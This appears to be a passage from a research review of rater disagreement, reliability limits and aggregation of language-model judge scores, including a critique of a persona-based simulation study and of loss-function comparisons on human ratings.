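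Agreement looks worse when raters may declare a tie. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalysed MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged every pair of answers. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the pairs, but this can include pairs where one expert declared a tie and the other picked a winner. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people comparing AI-generated research ideas gave the same verdict 44% of the time and contradicted each other only 10% of the time. In most of their disagreements, one person preferred an idea and the other called a tie. Some questions also produce far more ties than others. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova et al., 2026) reports ties in 65% of judgments about trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% of judgments about the overall winner.

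For ratings, researchers often report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, computed it for three sets of software ratings. In the first, three people rated each of 1,163 summaries of computer code, and alpha was 0.75 for content adequacy, 0.52 for conciseness and 0.50 for fluency. In the second, nine students rated the readability of 124 pieces of code, and alpha was only 0.23. In the third, six raters scored descriptions of code changes from 0 to 4, and their scores were spread over two points or more on nearly half of the items.

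### Whether people repeat their own judgments

Two annotators could disagree because they want different things or because each is inconsistent. Asking the same annotator the same question twice helps to distinguish these causes.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people judged which chatbot answers they preferred for questions they had asked in the past. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". A switch to "about the same" counted as a change, and the sample is so small that the gap between the two rates could be due to chance. Still, changing about a third of the judgments is a lot of noise when people are judging their own preferences.

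In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for accidental repeats in PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with chatbots and their ratings of the replies. They found 683 cases in which one person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of these (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They then examined 44 inconsistent cases with identical exchanges. One person had scored the same routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 cases the person probably had no real opinion, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. For example, someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and later evasive.

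People can be consistent with themselves and still disagree with each other. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) shows this for ratings of how similar two responses are, which is a different task from rating preference. People's ratings were highly stable when the same pair came back after a delay in the opposite order, but alpha between raters was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. The average of repeated ratings by one such person would converge on a number that other people don't share.

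### Where the disagreement comes from

Carelessness produces the errors closest to random noise, but it explains only part of the disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read the answers they were comparing. Re-reading was more common among those who agreed with each other. Switching between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed, which suggests hesitation over a close call. Careless errors average out only if they don't depend on the answers, and a tired rater may pick whichever answer looks thorough.

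If a strict rater takes two points off every answer and the developer assigns raters to answers at random, the strictness adds noise but favours no answer. If strict raters get all the coding questions, every coding answer scores too low, and averaging more of those raters doesn't fix it. Asking raters to compare two answers removes this problem, but raters still differ in how much better one answer must be before they stop calling the pair a tie.

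People with different priorities can see the same qualities in two answers and still choose differently. *JudgeProfile* asked seven people about 21 pairs of answers on which language models had disagreed. Two people chose the same overall winner only 57.6% of the time, but they agreed 92.8% of the time on attributes, such as which answer was more specific. The sample was small and hand-picked. In the much larger test with language models as judges, agreement on attributes was also high on average, but when two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time. Different priorities therefore probably don't fully explain why judges choose different winners.

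Differences in preference between whole groups are harder to show. Jha looked at the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs, but random noise could produce a figure this high. If both groups had the same tastes, nobody declared a tie, and every rater picked the better answer 80% of the time, the groups would still choose opposite winners on 11% of such pairs. Petrova et al. found clearer differences by age, which could substantially change a model's ranking.

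Whether differences in values count as noise depends on whose preference the score is meant to represent. If u is the average over a population and the raters are a random sample of it, their differences average out. If the raters are mostly young and the users are mostly old, the average converges to the wrong value. If u is one person's preference, the average of everyone else's ratings can be wrong for that person no matter how many ratings are collected.

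Ambiguous prompts and instructions make people answer different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues note that "helpful" can mean informative, emotionally supportive or easy to act on. A rater who always takes it to mean "informative" will pass any consistency check. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how language models and people sorted texts into categories, and found that the models disagreed with people mostly on texts that people also disagreed about. This suggests that the texts or the instructions were often unclear. When raters understand a question differently, averaging their ratings gives a precise number that mixes answers to different questions.

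Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis of PluriHarms provides the most direct evidence that annotators' inconsistency isn't just random noise. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were on a scale from 0 to 100. The less consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points lower on average, whereas random noise would have left the two halves with the same average. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Part of this could be an artefact, because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The result also doesn't show which group was right, but it does mean that filtering out inconsistent raters changes what the model is trained to predict as well as reducing the noise.

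Other biases may be smaller than developers fear. Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, reports that in its own data substance mattered about 2.5 times as much as surface features, and people did not prefer longer answers. But it also found that people reward flattery, and that pooling everyone's preferences makes this effect look more than twice as large as it is.

### The ceiling on prediction

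To calculate the limit that disagreement puts on R², write a single rating as y = m + e, where m is again the average rating from a very large panel and e is one rater's deviation from it. The reliability of one rater is

r = Var(m) / Var(y).

A predictor that uses only the prompt and the answer can do no better than predict m, which gives a squared error of Var(e). The highest possible R² is therefore 1 − Var(e)/Var(y), which equals r.

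Averaging the ratings of M people divides the variance of the deviation by M, if the deviations are independent. The reliability of the average is therefore

Var(m) / [Var(m) + Var(e)/M] = Mr / [1 + (M − 1)r].

If r = 0.5 and M = 3, the formula gives 1.5/2 = 0.75. The table applies it to the figures from He and colleagues, treating alpha as a rough estimate of r.

| What people rated | One rater | Average of three | Average of nine |
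|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy of a code summary | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Fluency of a code summary | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Readability of code | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.73 |

An R² means little unless the developer also reports how many people rated each answer. An aggregator with an R² of 0.4 on single ratings of fluency has captured 80% of the predictable variance. With the same predictions, its R² would be 0.6 against averages of three ratings.

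Some panels agree so well that the ceiling hardly matters. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, nine people's ratings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. The formula gives a reliability of 0.996 for their average, which matches the measured value. Reliability also depends on the answers being rated. It is higher when a sample includes both excellent and terrible answers, because the differences in quality are larger relative to the raters' errors.

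A high reliability doesn't mean that the ratings are right, because any bias that all the raters share is part of m.

The ceiling also applies only to predictors that know nothing about the rater. The network in *LLM-Rubric*, which has parameters for each rater, can exceed it. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) gave a language model examples of one person's earlier judgments, which improved its predictions of that person's new judgments by up to 9.9 percentage points. For such predictors, the limit is how consistently each person repeats their own judgments.

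Comparisons have a similar ceiling. If a share q of people prefer the more popular answer in a pair, two people agree with probability A = q² + (1 − q)². A predictor that always picks the popular answer matches one person with probability q. Solving for q gives

highest possible accuracy = ½[1 + √(2A − 1)].

If q varies between pairs, the true limit is somewhat lower. For the two authors in the tutoring study, A was 0.696, so the limit is about 81%. The language model matched them 73.5% of the time on average, more often than they matched each other. This doesn't make the model a better judge than a person, since a perfect predictor of popular opinion would score higher.

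A model looks even better when it is compared with pooled human labels, because these are less noisy than any one person's. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of people comparing two arguments agreed 56% of the time, and a language model matched the majority vote 72% of the time. He et al. correct for this by holding out each human rater in turn and comparing that person with the median of the others. With this correction, the best language-model judge did worse overall than the held-out human on all three software datasets.

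He and colleagues also tested a claim that judges outperform people on the most disputed items. Selecting items on which the panel disagrees automatically lowers agreement within the panel but doesn't affect an outsider's score in the same way. When they put a human in the outsider's role, that person seemed to have the same advantage over the panel in judging the content of disputed code summaries.

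### Estimating each rater's reliability

If some raters are more accurate than others, a plain average wastes information. The classic remedy is a model that Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979. When raters label each answer good or bad, the model works as follows.

1. Estimate the consensus. Start with the share of raters who called each answer good, and treat it as the probability that the answer is good.
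2. Estimate each rater's error rates. Count how often the rater calls good answers bad and bad answers good, weighting each answer by its current probability.
3. Estimate the consensus again, giving more weight to votes from raters with low error rates. Then return to step 2, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, and good and bad answers are equally common. A vote from the accurate rater multiplies the odds that their label is correct by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a vote from either of the others multiplies them by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. If the accurate rater calls an answer good and the other two call it bad, a majority vote labels it bad, but the odds that it is good are 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4, a probability of 80%.

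Multiplying the odds is valid only if the raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed, which is a poor assumption for language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine gave only about as much information as two independent judges, because their errors were correlated. If nine independent judges who are each right 70% of the time all call an answer good, the probability that it is good is 99.95%. If two such judges do, it is 84%. Shared biases can also distort the estimated error rates, which is worse than losing information. Raters who all overrate long answers agree with each other, so the method estimates low error rates for them and treats an accurate rater who disagrees as unreliable.

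Several models from 2026 apply the same idea to comparisons made by language models. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each judge k a sensitivity γₖ in the Bradley-Terry model:

P(judge k prefers a to b) = σ(γₖ[s(a) − s(b)]).

When two answers' scores differ by 1, a judge with sensitivity γ = 3 picks the better answer 95% of the time, and a judge with γ = 0.2 picks it 55% of the time. Training estimates the scores and the sensitivities together, without human labels. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the ordinary model's 95% confidence intervals contained the true scores less often as the data grew, because ignoring the differences between judges biases the scores, and more data shrinks the intervals around the biased values.

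*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar model on eight language models comparing summaries of news articles. The average rank correlation with human scores was 0.505, only slightly above the 0.494 obtained by assuming that all judges had the same sensitivity. The estimated sensitivities had a correlation of 0.72 with the judges' accuracy but 0.90 with their internal consistency, meaning how rarely they preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. A judge that consistently prefers longer answers would score well on consistency. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that without trusted labels, no method of this kind can tell a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority.

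A single sensitivity per judge also can't represent expertise. If every sensitivity γₖ is positive, all judges must rank the answers in the same order and can differ only in how sharply they do so. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which code A is correct but terse, and code B is polished but has a fatal bug. A coding expert prefers A 62% of the time, while each of two general judges prefers it only 15% of the time. A wins 31% of the pooled comparisons, and collecting more only makes it look more certain that B is better. The paper's model adds terms for each judge's systematic departures from the consensus, which reveal that the expert disagrees. The consensus still ranks B first, so the developer has to know to trust the expert.

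These models are less necessary for the judges in an aggregator fitted to human labels, because the labels show which judges predict well. They could be more useful for weighting the human raters before fitting.

### Noise to remove or information to keep

Developers commonly reduce several people's judgments to one label and discard items with too much disagreement. This makes sense because a reward has to be a single number and averaging cancels a lot of error. Jha found that ranking the six models in MultiPref by the experts' labels gave the same order as ranking them by the crowdworkers' labels. Some disagreement that looks like a difference in values is also just error. If someone rates the same greeting 10, 50 and 100, a model that reproduced those ratings would be learning noise rather than a minority view.

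*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026), however, reviews arguments that disagreement often reflects real differences in interpretation, which a majority vote erases, and extends those arguments from ordinary raters to experts. He and colleagues argue that subjective qualities may have no single correct rating to recover. Jha's stable ranking is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it depended on having only a few models with fairly large gaps between them. With ten models spread over the same range, Jha estimates an 86% chance that changing the raters would change the rank of at least one. Training a reward model on individual labels also lacks the benefit of averaging over thousands of comparisons, though Jha did not test this directly.

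Much of the dispute is over whether the disagreement is predictable. *PERSONAJUDGE* shows that a person's earlier judgments help to predict the next one, so the disagreement isn't all noise. But this doesn't prove that the disagreement is about values, since a habit of using only the top of the scale is predictable too. Asking people to repeat judgments and to explain what they took the question to mean would separate these cases better than any calculation on single labels.

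Language models can't yet reliably fill in the missing opinions. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) tested whether models can predict how much people will disagree. Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers did significantly worse when human opinions varied widely, and making them reason for longer didn't help. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of language models. In the tutoring study, however, the model's probabilities closely matched how often the two authors agreed. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that different models' answers differ more on texts that people disagree about. Comparing several models may therefore identify disputed answers even if no single model can predict what share of people hold each view.

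Removing disputed labels limits the cases to which a model's reported accuracy applies. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had 821 usable judgments but kept only the 291 in which people strongly preferred one answer, because weaker preferences were less repeatable. Its model's accuracy of 72.8% therefore applies only to clear cases, and users will also meet less clear ones. Keeping every rater's label takes almost no extra effort and lets researchers decide later which to remove. If a dataset records only the average of 5.9 for answer A, nobody can find out later that three people gave it a 1, or ask them why.

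## Experiments in which the preferences were simulated

Researchers can ask a simulated rater the same question as often as they like. If they add errors to its ratings, they still know the original ratings. This makes simulation a convenient way to test an aggregator, as long as the results carry over to people.

Sprejer and colleagues used language models both as judges, which supplied the inputs, and as personas, which supplied the labels. Each persona was told to play a particular person, with a name and a one-line biography in its prompt. It rated how much it liked an answer from 0 to 10, going by its own taste and no rubric. For example, the Child persona is 8 to 12 years old and likes fun explanations, while the Lawyer wants precise wording and attention to edge cases.

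The persona study took its prompts and answers from the public dataset described in *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). Cui and colleagues collected about 64,000 prompts and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then rated every answer for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In most of its tests, the persona study replaced these ratings with its own labels.

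### Two versions, and what rescaling explains

Sprejer and colleagues began the project at a 48-hour hackathon, posted a first version on 31 July 2025 and published an expanded paper that October. In both versions, each answer received a score from one randomly chosen persona, and the team trained a small neural network and a generalised additive model using squared error as the loss.

| | July 2025 | October 2025 |
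|---|---|---|
| Personas | 8 | 14 |
| Answers | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| R², neural network | 0.57 | 0.578 |
| R², additive model | 0.56 | 0.575 |
| R², linear baseline | – | 0.544 |
| R², mean of the ten judges | 0.24 | 0.498 |
| R², best single judge | – | 0.353 |

In the July version, the mean squared error was 3.06 for the network, 3.11 for the additive model and 5.36 for the plain mean, so fitting appeared to help a lot. In the October version, the fitted models scored about the same, but the R² of the plain mean was more than twice as high. The two versions use different answers and personas, and apparently different judges, since Faustino plots July scores for relevance, style and privacy, which are not on the October panel. The change therefore has several possible causes, but the scale of the mean is an obvious candidate.

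Judges score from 0 to 4 and personas from 0 to 10. Let p be the prediction of a fixed rule, p̄ and ȳ the averages of the predictions and labels, s_p and s_y their standard deviations, and r their correlation. Then

mean squared error = (p̄ − ȳ)² + (s_p − r s_y)² + (1 − r²) s_y².

The first term is large if the predictions are too high or too low overall, and the second is large if they are too spread out or too bunched together. Fitting a straight line to the predictions removes both terms but gives no information about which judges matter. A rule that ranks the answers well can therefore have a poor R² simply because its scale is wrong.

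The October paper converts the mean to the 0-to-10 scale by a fixed formula, which gives 0.498. Its linear baselines fit a two-parameter straight line to a single input, either the mean or the best judge, and reach 0.544. The additive model, which gives every judge its own curve, adds another 0.031. Rescaling therefore accounts for 0.046 of the additive model's 0.077 gain over the mean, or about 60%.

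Rescaling may have explained a larger share of the gap in July. The July errors and R² values imply that the labels had a variance of about 7.1. If a straight line fitted to the July mean had reached the October R² of 0.544, its squared error would have been about 3.24, and rescaling would explain roughly nine tenths of the gap between 5.36 and 3.06. This estimate is rough because the R² comes from different data. A linear regression of the July labels on the July mean would give the actual share.

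The paper gives no error bars for these results, but the October test set contained 400 answers, so each R² has a standard error of about 0.03. Differences between methods are more certain because all the methods were tested on the same answers, but the 0.003 difference between the network and the additive model is still too small to be meaningful.

An appendix to the paper also reports correlations between the mean judge score and the labels, which are inconsistent with the main results. The correlation with the mixed persona labels is 0.62, so a linear fit to the mean could not have an R² above 0.62² = 0.38 on that sample, yet the main result for the rescaled mean is 0.498. For GPT-4's original ratings, the correlation is 0.89, which implies an R² of 0.79 for a linear fit, but the paper's best fitted aggregator reaches only 0.625 on those ratings. The appendix probably uses a different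 sample or calculation. Until the discrepancy is explained, there is little reason to trust the second decimal place of any of these figures.

### A better model or a quieter label?

The mixed labels contain a lot of disagreement, since a CEO and a child may score the same answer very differently. Sprejer and colleagues repeated the experiment with other targets to see how much this mattered. When the label was the mean score of all 14 personas, the additive model's R² rose from 0.575 to 0.695. With a separate model for each persona, R² ranged from 0.442 for the Child to 0.693 for the Student.

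They conclude that diverse preferences limit performance more than the aggregator does. That is a reasonable reading of the R² values, but those values don't show whether the model trained on means is any better. Squared error has the same target whether the model is trained on means or on the scores of randomly chosen personas, because the average of those scores is the mean over personas. The only certain change is in the labels used for testing.

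Let ρ be the share of the variance in single persona scores that the 14-persona mean accounts for. If one set of predictions is tested on both kinds of label, then, apart from chance,

R² on single scores = ρ × R² on means,

which is the reliability ceiling in another form. If ρ is 0.83, a model with an R² of 0.575 on single scores already has an R² of 0.69 on means, and the whole improvement comes from the test labels. If ρ is 0.9, the same model has an R² of 0.64 on means, so training on means really did help.

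The experiment that would tell these apart needs two more numbers:

| | Tested on one persona's score | Tested on the mean of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on one persona's score | 0.575 | missing |
| Trained on the mean of 14 | missing | 0.695 |

Comparing the two rows within either column would show the effect of cleaner training labels. The team already had all the data needed to fill in the table.

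In theory, noise in the training labels should have only a small effect. Fitting p parameters to n noisy labels by least squares adds roughly p/n times the noise variance to the squared error. The team had 1,600 training labels, and the additive model has perhaps 50 to 100 effective parameters, so the noise should lower R² by about 0.01 to 0.03. Cleaner training labels could raise R² by no more than that, so most of the 0.12 rise is probably due to the test labels.

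The spread between personas also has more than one possible cause. Sprejer and colleagues suggest that some personas rate more consistently than others. But the Student's biography includes a preference for step-by-step explanations and examples, which are also criteria in the explanatory depth rubric, while no judge scores whether an answer is fun or encouraging. The Child's low R² could just mean that the panel doesn't measure what the Child likes. Having each persona rate the same answers twice would separate the two explanations. If the Child's two sets of scores agree closely, its ratings are predictable in principle and the panel needs another judge.

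### Corrupting the labels

The team then replaced a growing share of the personas in the training data with biased versions. One kind of bias added random variation of about 3 points to each rating. Another moved all of a rater's scores up or down by as much as 2 points. The third compressed the rating scale from 0–10 to 2–8.

Random noise did the least harm, and R² was still above 0.50 when 30% of the personas were noisy. Shifts and compression did more harm, with R² falling below 0.40 at 50% contamination, and compression was the worst. This broadly agrees with theory, since only shifts and compression change the value that squared error trains the model to predict.

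The size of the fall is harder to explain. Compression turns a rating of y into 2 + 0.6y. If it affects half the labels at random, the average label for an answer worth y is

½y + ½(2 + 0.6y) = 1 + 0.8y.

The fitted model then predicts 8.2 instead of 9, and 3.4 instead of 3. With the July label variance of 7.1 and an assumed average rating of 6.5, the extra squared error is 0.04 × (4.1 + 1.5²) = 0.25, where 4.1 is the variance of the predictions. R² should drop from 0.575 to about 0.54 on clean test labels, or to about 0.53 if the test labels were compressed too. Neither is close to 0.40, so something other than compression as described probably contributed. A shift in the ratings would bring R² closer to 0.40. If half the raters score 2 points too high, every prediction rises by 1 and R² falls to about 0.43, but equal numbers of upward and downward shifts would largely cancel.

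R² also overstates the practical harm of these errors for some uses. Replacing every prediction f by 1 + 0.8f would disrupt a cascade with a fixed cut-off, but it would not affect a developer who only picks the best of several answers, because the order of the answers stays the same. Reporting a rank correlation alongside R² would have shown whether the contamination changed that order or only the predicted values.

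Compression can change the order of the answers if only some personas compress their ratings, because those personas then have less influence on the average. Suppose the Novelist gives one answer a 9 and another a 3, while the Lawyer gives them 4 and 9. The first answer wins on average, 6.5 to 6. If the Novelist has the same tastes but compresses those ratings to 7.4 and 3.8, the second answer wins, 6.4 to 5.7.

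None of these biases depends on a feature of the answer, such as its length or tone. Biases that do are harder to handle than a uniform shift, like the one-level shift that Afsharrad and colleagues applied to ordinal labels. Simulation would be well suited to studying them because the original scores remain available for comparison. A researcher could add a point to the persona's score for every 200 words, train on the result, and measure how much of the unwanted preference for length the aggregator learns.

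### Distorting the judges

In another test, the team distorted the judges' scores and left the labels unchanged. The distortions made judges too harsh or too generous, pulled their scores towards the middle, or shifted them all up or down. The R² of the plain mean dropped by as much as 40%. The R² of the fitted models hardly changed, and that of the additive model changed least.

How to interpret this result depends on whether the team refitted the aggregator after distorting the scores. The paper doesn't explicitly say, but it explains that fitted models learn each judge's calibration "during training" and can therefore compensate for distortions. This explanation works only if the training data included the distorted scores.

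With refitting, the result was almost guaranteed, because all the distortions preserve the order of a judge's scores and so lose little information. If a judge's score J becomes T(J), an additive model can replace its old curve g with g(T⁻¹(·)) and make exactly the same predictions. A linear model can offset a shift by changing its constant, but it can't fully undo a curved distortion. The plain mean has no parameters to adjust.

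The experiment gives little evidence about what happens when judges drift after deployment and the aggregator isn't refitted. Suppose a linear aggregator's weights add up to 2, and an update to the underlying model raises every judge's scores by half a point. All the aggregator's predictions then rise by one point, which puts any fixed threshold in the wrong place. To test this, the team would have to fit the aggregator on the original scores, freeze it, and then distort the judges' scores. They could also try distortions that change how a judge ranks responses, such as a truthfulness judge starting to reward confident wording, which recalibration can't correct using that judge's score alone.

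### Why harmlessness counted for so little

To see what each judge contributed, Faustino and his team plotted partial dependence curves for the July additive model. For each curve, they set one judge's score to the same value for every answer, left the other scores unchanged, averaged the predictions, and repeated this for other values. The curves for relevance, reasoning, conciseness and style rose steadily. Those for harmlessness, privacy and bias were flat or rose and fell with no clear trend.

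The October paper found a similar result for harmlessness: the judges for honesty, harmlessness and explanatory depth contributed least. Sprejer and colleagues call this concerning for safety-critical uses. The most important judges were those for truthfulness, instruction following, clarity, conciseness and logical consistency.

Their measure of importance is 1 minus the p-value of each judge's curve, which is a poor guide to how much a judge matters. A p-value reflects the strength of the evidence that a curve isn't flat, which depends on the number of answers and the spread of the scores as well as the size of the effect. A judge with a tiny effect can therefore score nearly 1 if the evidence for it is strong, just like a judge with a very large effect. The team repeated the analysis 20 times and got stable rankings, but the runs differed only in small changes to the model's settings,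 so this stability doesn't show that a new sample of answers would give the same ranking.

Still, there is good reason to expect any model trained this way to respond weakly to harmlessness. Cui and colleagues write that they did not intentionally add safety-oriented conversations to UltraFeedback. If nearly every answer is harmless, scoring the harmful ones correctly does little to reduce the squared error.

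Suppose one answer in 1,000 is harmful, and people deduct 6 points for harm. The harmlessness judge gives a harmful answer 0 and a safe one 3.6, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The noise-free scores have a variance of 0.001 × 0.999 × 3.6², or 0.013, and the noise has a variance of 0.04. The fitted slope is therefore 0.013/0.053, or about a quarter, of its correct size, according to the attenuation formula. A linear aggregator would deduct 1.5 points from a harmful answer instead of 6.

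This slope minimises the average error, because a steeper one would add more noise to the predictions for the 999 safe answers. Ignoring harmlessness would raise the squared error by 0.001 × 36 = 0.036, or half a percent of the label variance, which is too little to notice in an R² of 0.575.

An additive model could in principle learn a curve that is flat for safe answers and drops steeply for harmful ones. But 1,600 training answers would contain fewer than two harmful ones on average, and would have a one-in-five chance of containing none. The smoothness penalty would also discourage a steep drop supported by only one or two labels. If half the answers were harmful, the noise would hardly matter, and even the straight line would recover 99% of the correct slope.

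The choice of personas is a second possible explanation. Only the Parent, the Ethicist and the Privacy Advocate have biographies that clearly put safety or ethics first. If those three deducted 6 points from a harmful answer and the other eleven deducted none, the average deduction would be 1.3 points, and an aggregator that learned this perfectly would still appear insensitive to harm. Plotting the harmlessness scores and examining each persona's ratings of the lowest-scoring answers would help show which explanation is right.

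Prompts that produce harmful answers more often would also help. *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) describes UltraSafety, a dataset with 3,000 harmful instructions and 830 jailbreak prompts, written to get around a model's safety training. The answers come from 16 models of varying safety. GPT-4 only marked each answer as harmful or harmless, so a developer would still have to collect preference ratings. Adding a few hundred of these answers could give the harmlessness curve enough data without changing the rest of the fit much. Harmful answers would then be far more common in training than in use, so the developer should check that predictions for ordinary answers remain accurate.

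### Which losses the personas could compare

All the aggregators in the study minimise squared error. Sprejer and colleagues name robust losses and objectives based on rank or usefulness as future work.

Their data are well suited to comparing losses because each answer has 14 scores. A researcher could train separate models with squared error, absolute error, Huber loss and an ordinal loss, using one randomly chosen score per answer, as in the main experiment. Comparing the models' predictions with the mean, median and full distribution of the 14 scores would show what each loss had recovered. Human datasets rarely have enough raters per answer for this comparison.

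In the July results, the network's mean absolute error was 1.35 and its root mean squared error was √3.06 = 1.75, a ratio of 0.77. The ratio would be 0.80 if the errors were normally distributed, and well below that if a few were very large. So there is little sign of the gross mistakes that robust losses guard against, perhaps because language models don't misread the scale or click the wrong button. A robust loss might therefore be useful on human labels even if it doesn't help on these.

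### Models predicting models

The target in a simulation is known, but here a language model generated it. This matters most for the main R², because the judges and personas may make the same mistakes.

Several studies add to the evidence from judge panels that language models' errors overlap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares general language models with specialised scoring models and finds that the judges agree with each other more than with the labels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when one model grades others, each judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. *CARE* (2026) attributes part of the overlap to features such as verbosity and formality that sway all the judges.

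An aggregator looks better than it is when the simulated personas and the judges share errors. Suppose people's true preference u has a variance of 1, and language models also respond to an unrelated bias b with a variance of 1. The personas' labels are u + b, and the combined judge score is u + b plus random noise with a variance of 0.5. The best fit multiplies this score by 0.8 and has an R² of 0.8 against the labels. The same predictions have an R² of 0 against u, and rescaling them to fit u would raise it to only 0.4. The simulated data can't be used to detect this problem because they don't include u itself.

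How bad this is in practice depends on how closely personas resemble people. The evidence for language-model labels in general is fairly encouraging. Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with a given student 59.7% of the time on average, while pairs of students agreed with each other 55% to 58% of the time. GPT-4 also matched the students' majority vote more often than any single student did.

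But a judge can have a similar rate of agreement and still lean consistently in one direction. On reasoning questions, GPT-4 declared fewer ties than the students did and judged the model under test to have lost more often. The students' verdicts closely matched the results obtained when an expert worked out the correct answers. GPT-4 was also not given a persona in that test. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites findings that persona prompts reproduce human judgments better when people mostly agree and worse when their opinions diverge. The persona study relies on these prompts most when opinions diverge, since its purpose is to represent people who want different things.

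This objection does not apply to all of the study's results. The effect of rescaling the mean follows from arithmetic, and shifted or compressed labels would do similar harm whoever wrote them. But the ranking of the judges and the R² of 0.578 describe how Llama-3.1-405B rates answers when it plays these characters, and people could weigh truthfulness, clarity or safety quite differently.

Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge the circularity and propose collecting a small set of human ratings to calibrate the scale, check the ranking and look for failures. A later Manifund funding request by a member of the project, *interpretable multi llm judge system for alignment evaluation*, lists limited validation against human labels and limited improvement over baseline judges among its weaknesses. The request still describes the comparison with human ratings as planned.

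## Experiments comparing losses on human ratings

In theory, a model trained with squared error should have low squared error, and one trained to predict the exact rating should get it right more often. Only experiments on human ratings can show which model ranks answers better when labels are scarce and the judges are mediocre, and few of these experiments vary only the loss.

### Squared error against cross-entropy

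Sahoo and colleagues come closest. In their October 2025 preprint, a language model scores an answer and explains its score. A small model then predicts the human rating from the score and a numerical representation of the explanation. They used squared error to train a linear version of the small model that outputs a decimal number, and cross-entropy to train a classification version that outputs the most probable rating.

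They tried this with two judges, a general Llama model and Prometheus, a model trained specifically for grading. The human ratings came from a set of summaries rated on a seven-point scale and from HelpSteer2, where people rated the helpfulness of chatbot answers on a five-point scale. To imitate a project with few labels, they used a tenth of each training set (859 summaries and 2,030 answers) and averaged the results over ten random samples.

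The table shows two of the four combinations. Exact accuracy is the share of answers whose predicted rating matches the human rating. Kendall's rank correlation compares the number of answer pairs the predictions order correctly with the number they order incorrectly. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one.

| Data and judge | Model | Squared error | Exact accuracy | Kendall's rank correlation |
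|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Prometheus | Raw judge | 6.346 | 0.168 | 0.272 |
| | Squared error | 2.626 | 0.195 | 0.214 |
| | Cross-entropy | 3.237 | 0.229 | 0.212 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama | Raw judge | 2.188 | 0.303 | 0.160 |
| | Squared error | 1.366 | 0.297 | 0.184 |
| | Cross-entropy | 2.116 | 0.419 | 0.024 |

In all four combinations of dataset and judge, training with squared error gave the lower squared error, and training with cross-entropy gave the higher accuracy. With both judges, squared error raised Kendall's correlation, which measures ranking agreement, on HelpSteer2 but lowered it on the summaries, while cross-entropy lowered it on both datasets.

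The model in the last row predicts the right rating 42% of the time but barely distinguishes better answers from worse ones. A model that gave nearly every answer the most common rating would produce similar figures.

Squared-error loss can also reduce accuracy. With Prometheus on HelpSteer2, it lowered the squared error from 2.232 to 1.431, but exact accuracy fell from 0.355 to 0.291. Predictions near the mean may match few people's ratings, as with the 5.9 for answer A.

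### How much of the gain is only a better scale

The drop from 6.346 to 2.626 on the summaries looks large, but a model could achieve most of it without reading the summaries. Predictions with correlation r to the labels have a squared error of at least (1 − r²) times the variance of the labels. On the same summaries, the squared-error model built on Llama had an error of 2.700 and a correlation of 0.225, so the variance is at most about

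2.700 / (1 − 0.225²) = 2.84.

Always guessing the average rating gives a squared error equal to the variance of the ratings, so this guess alone achieves at least 94% of the improvement over the raw judge. The best fitted model has an R² of no more than about 0.08, and the cross-entropy model, at 3.237, does worse than the constant guess. Estimating an average takes very few labels, which helps explain why 86 labelled summaries were enough for the squared-error model to beat the raw judges.

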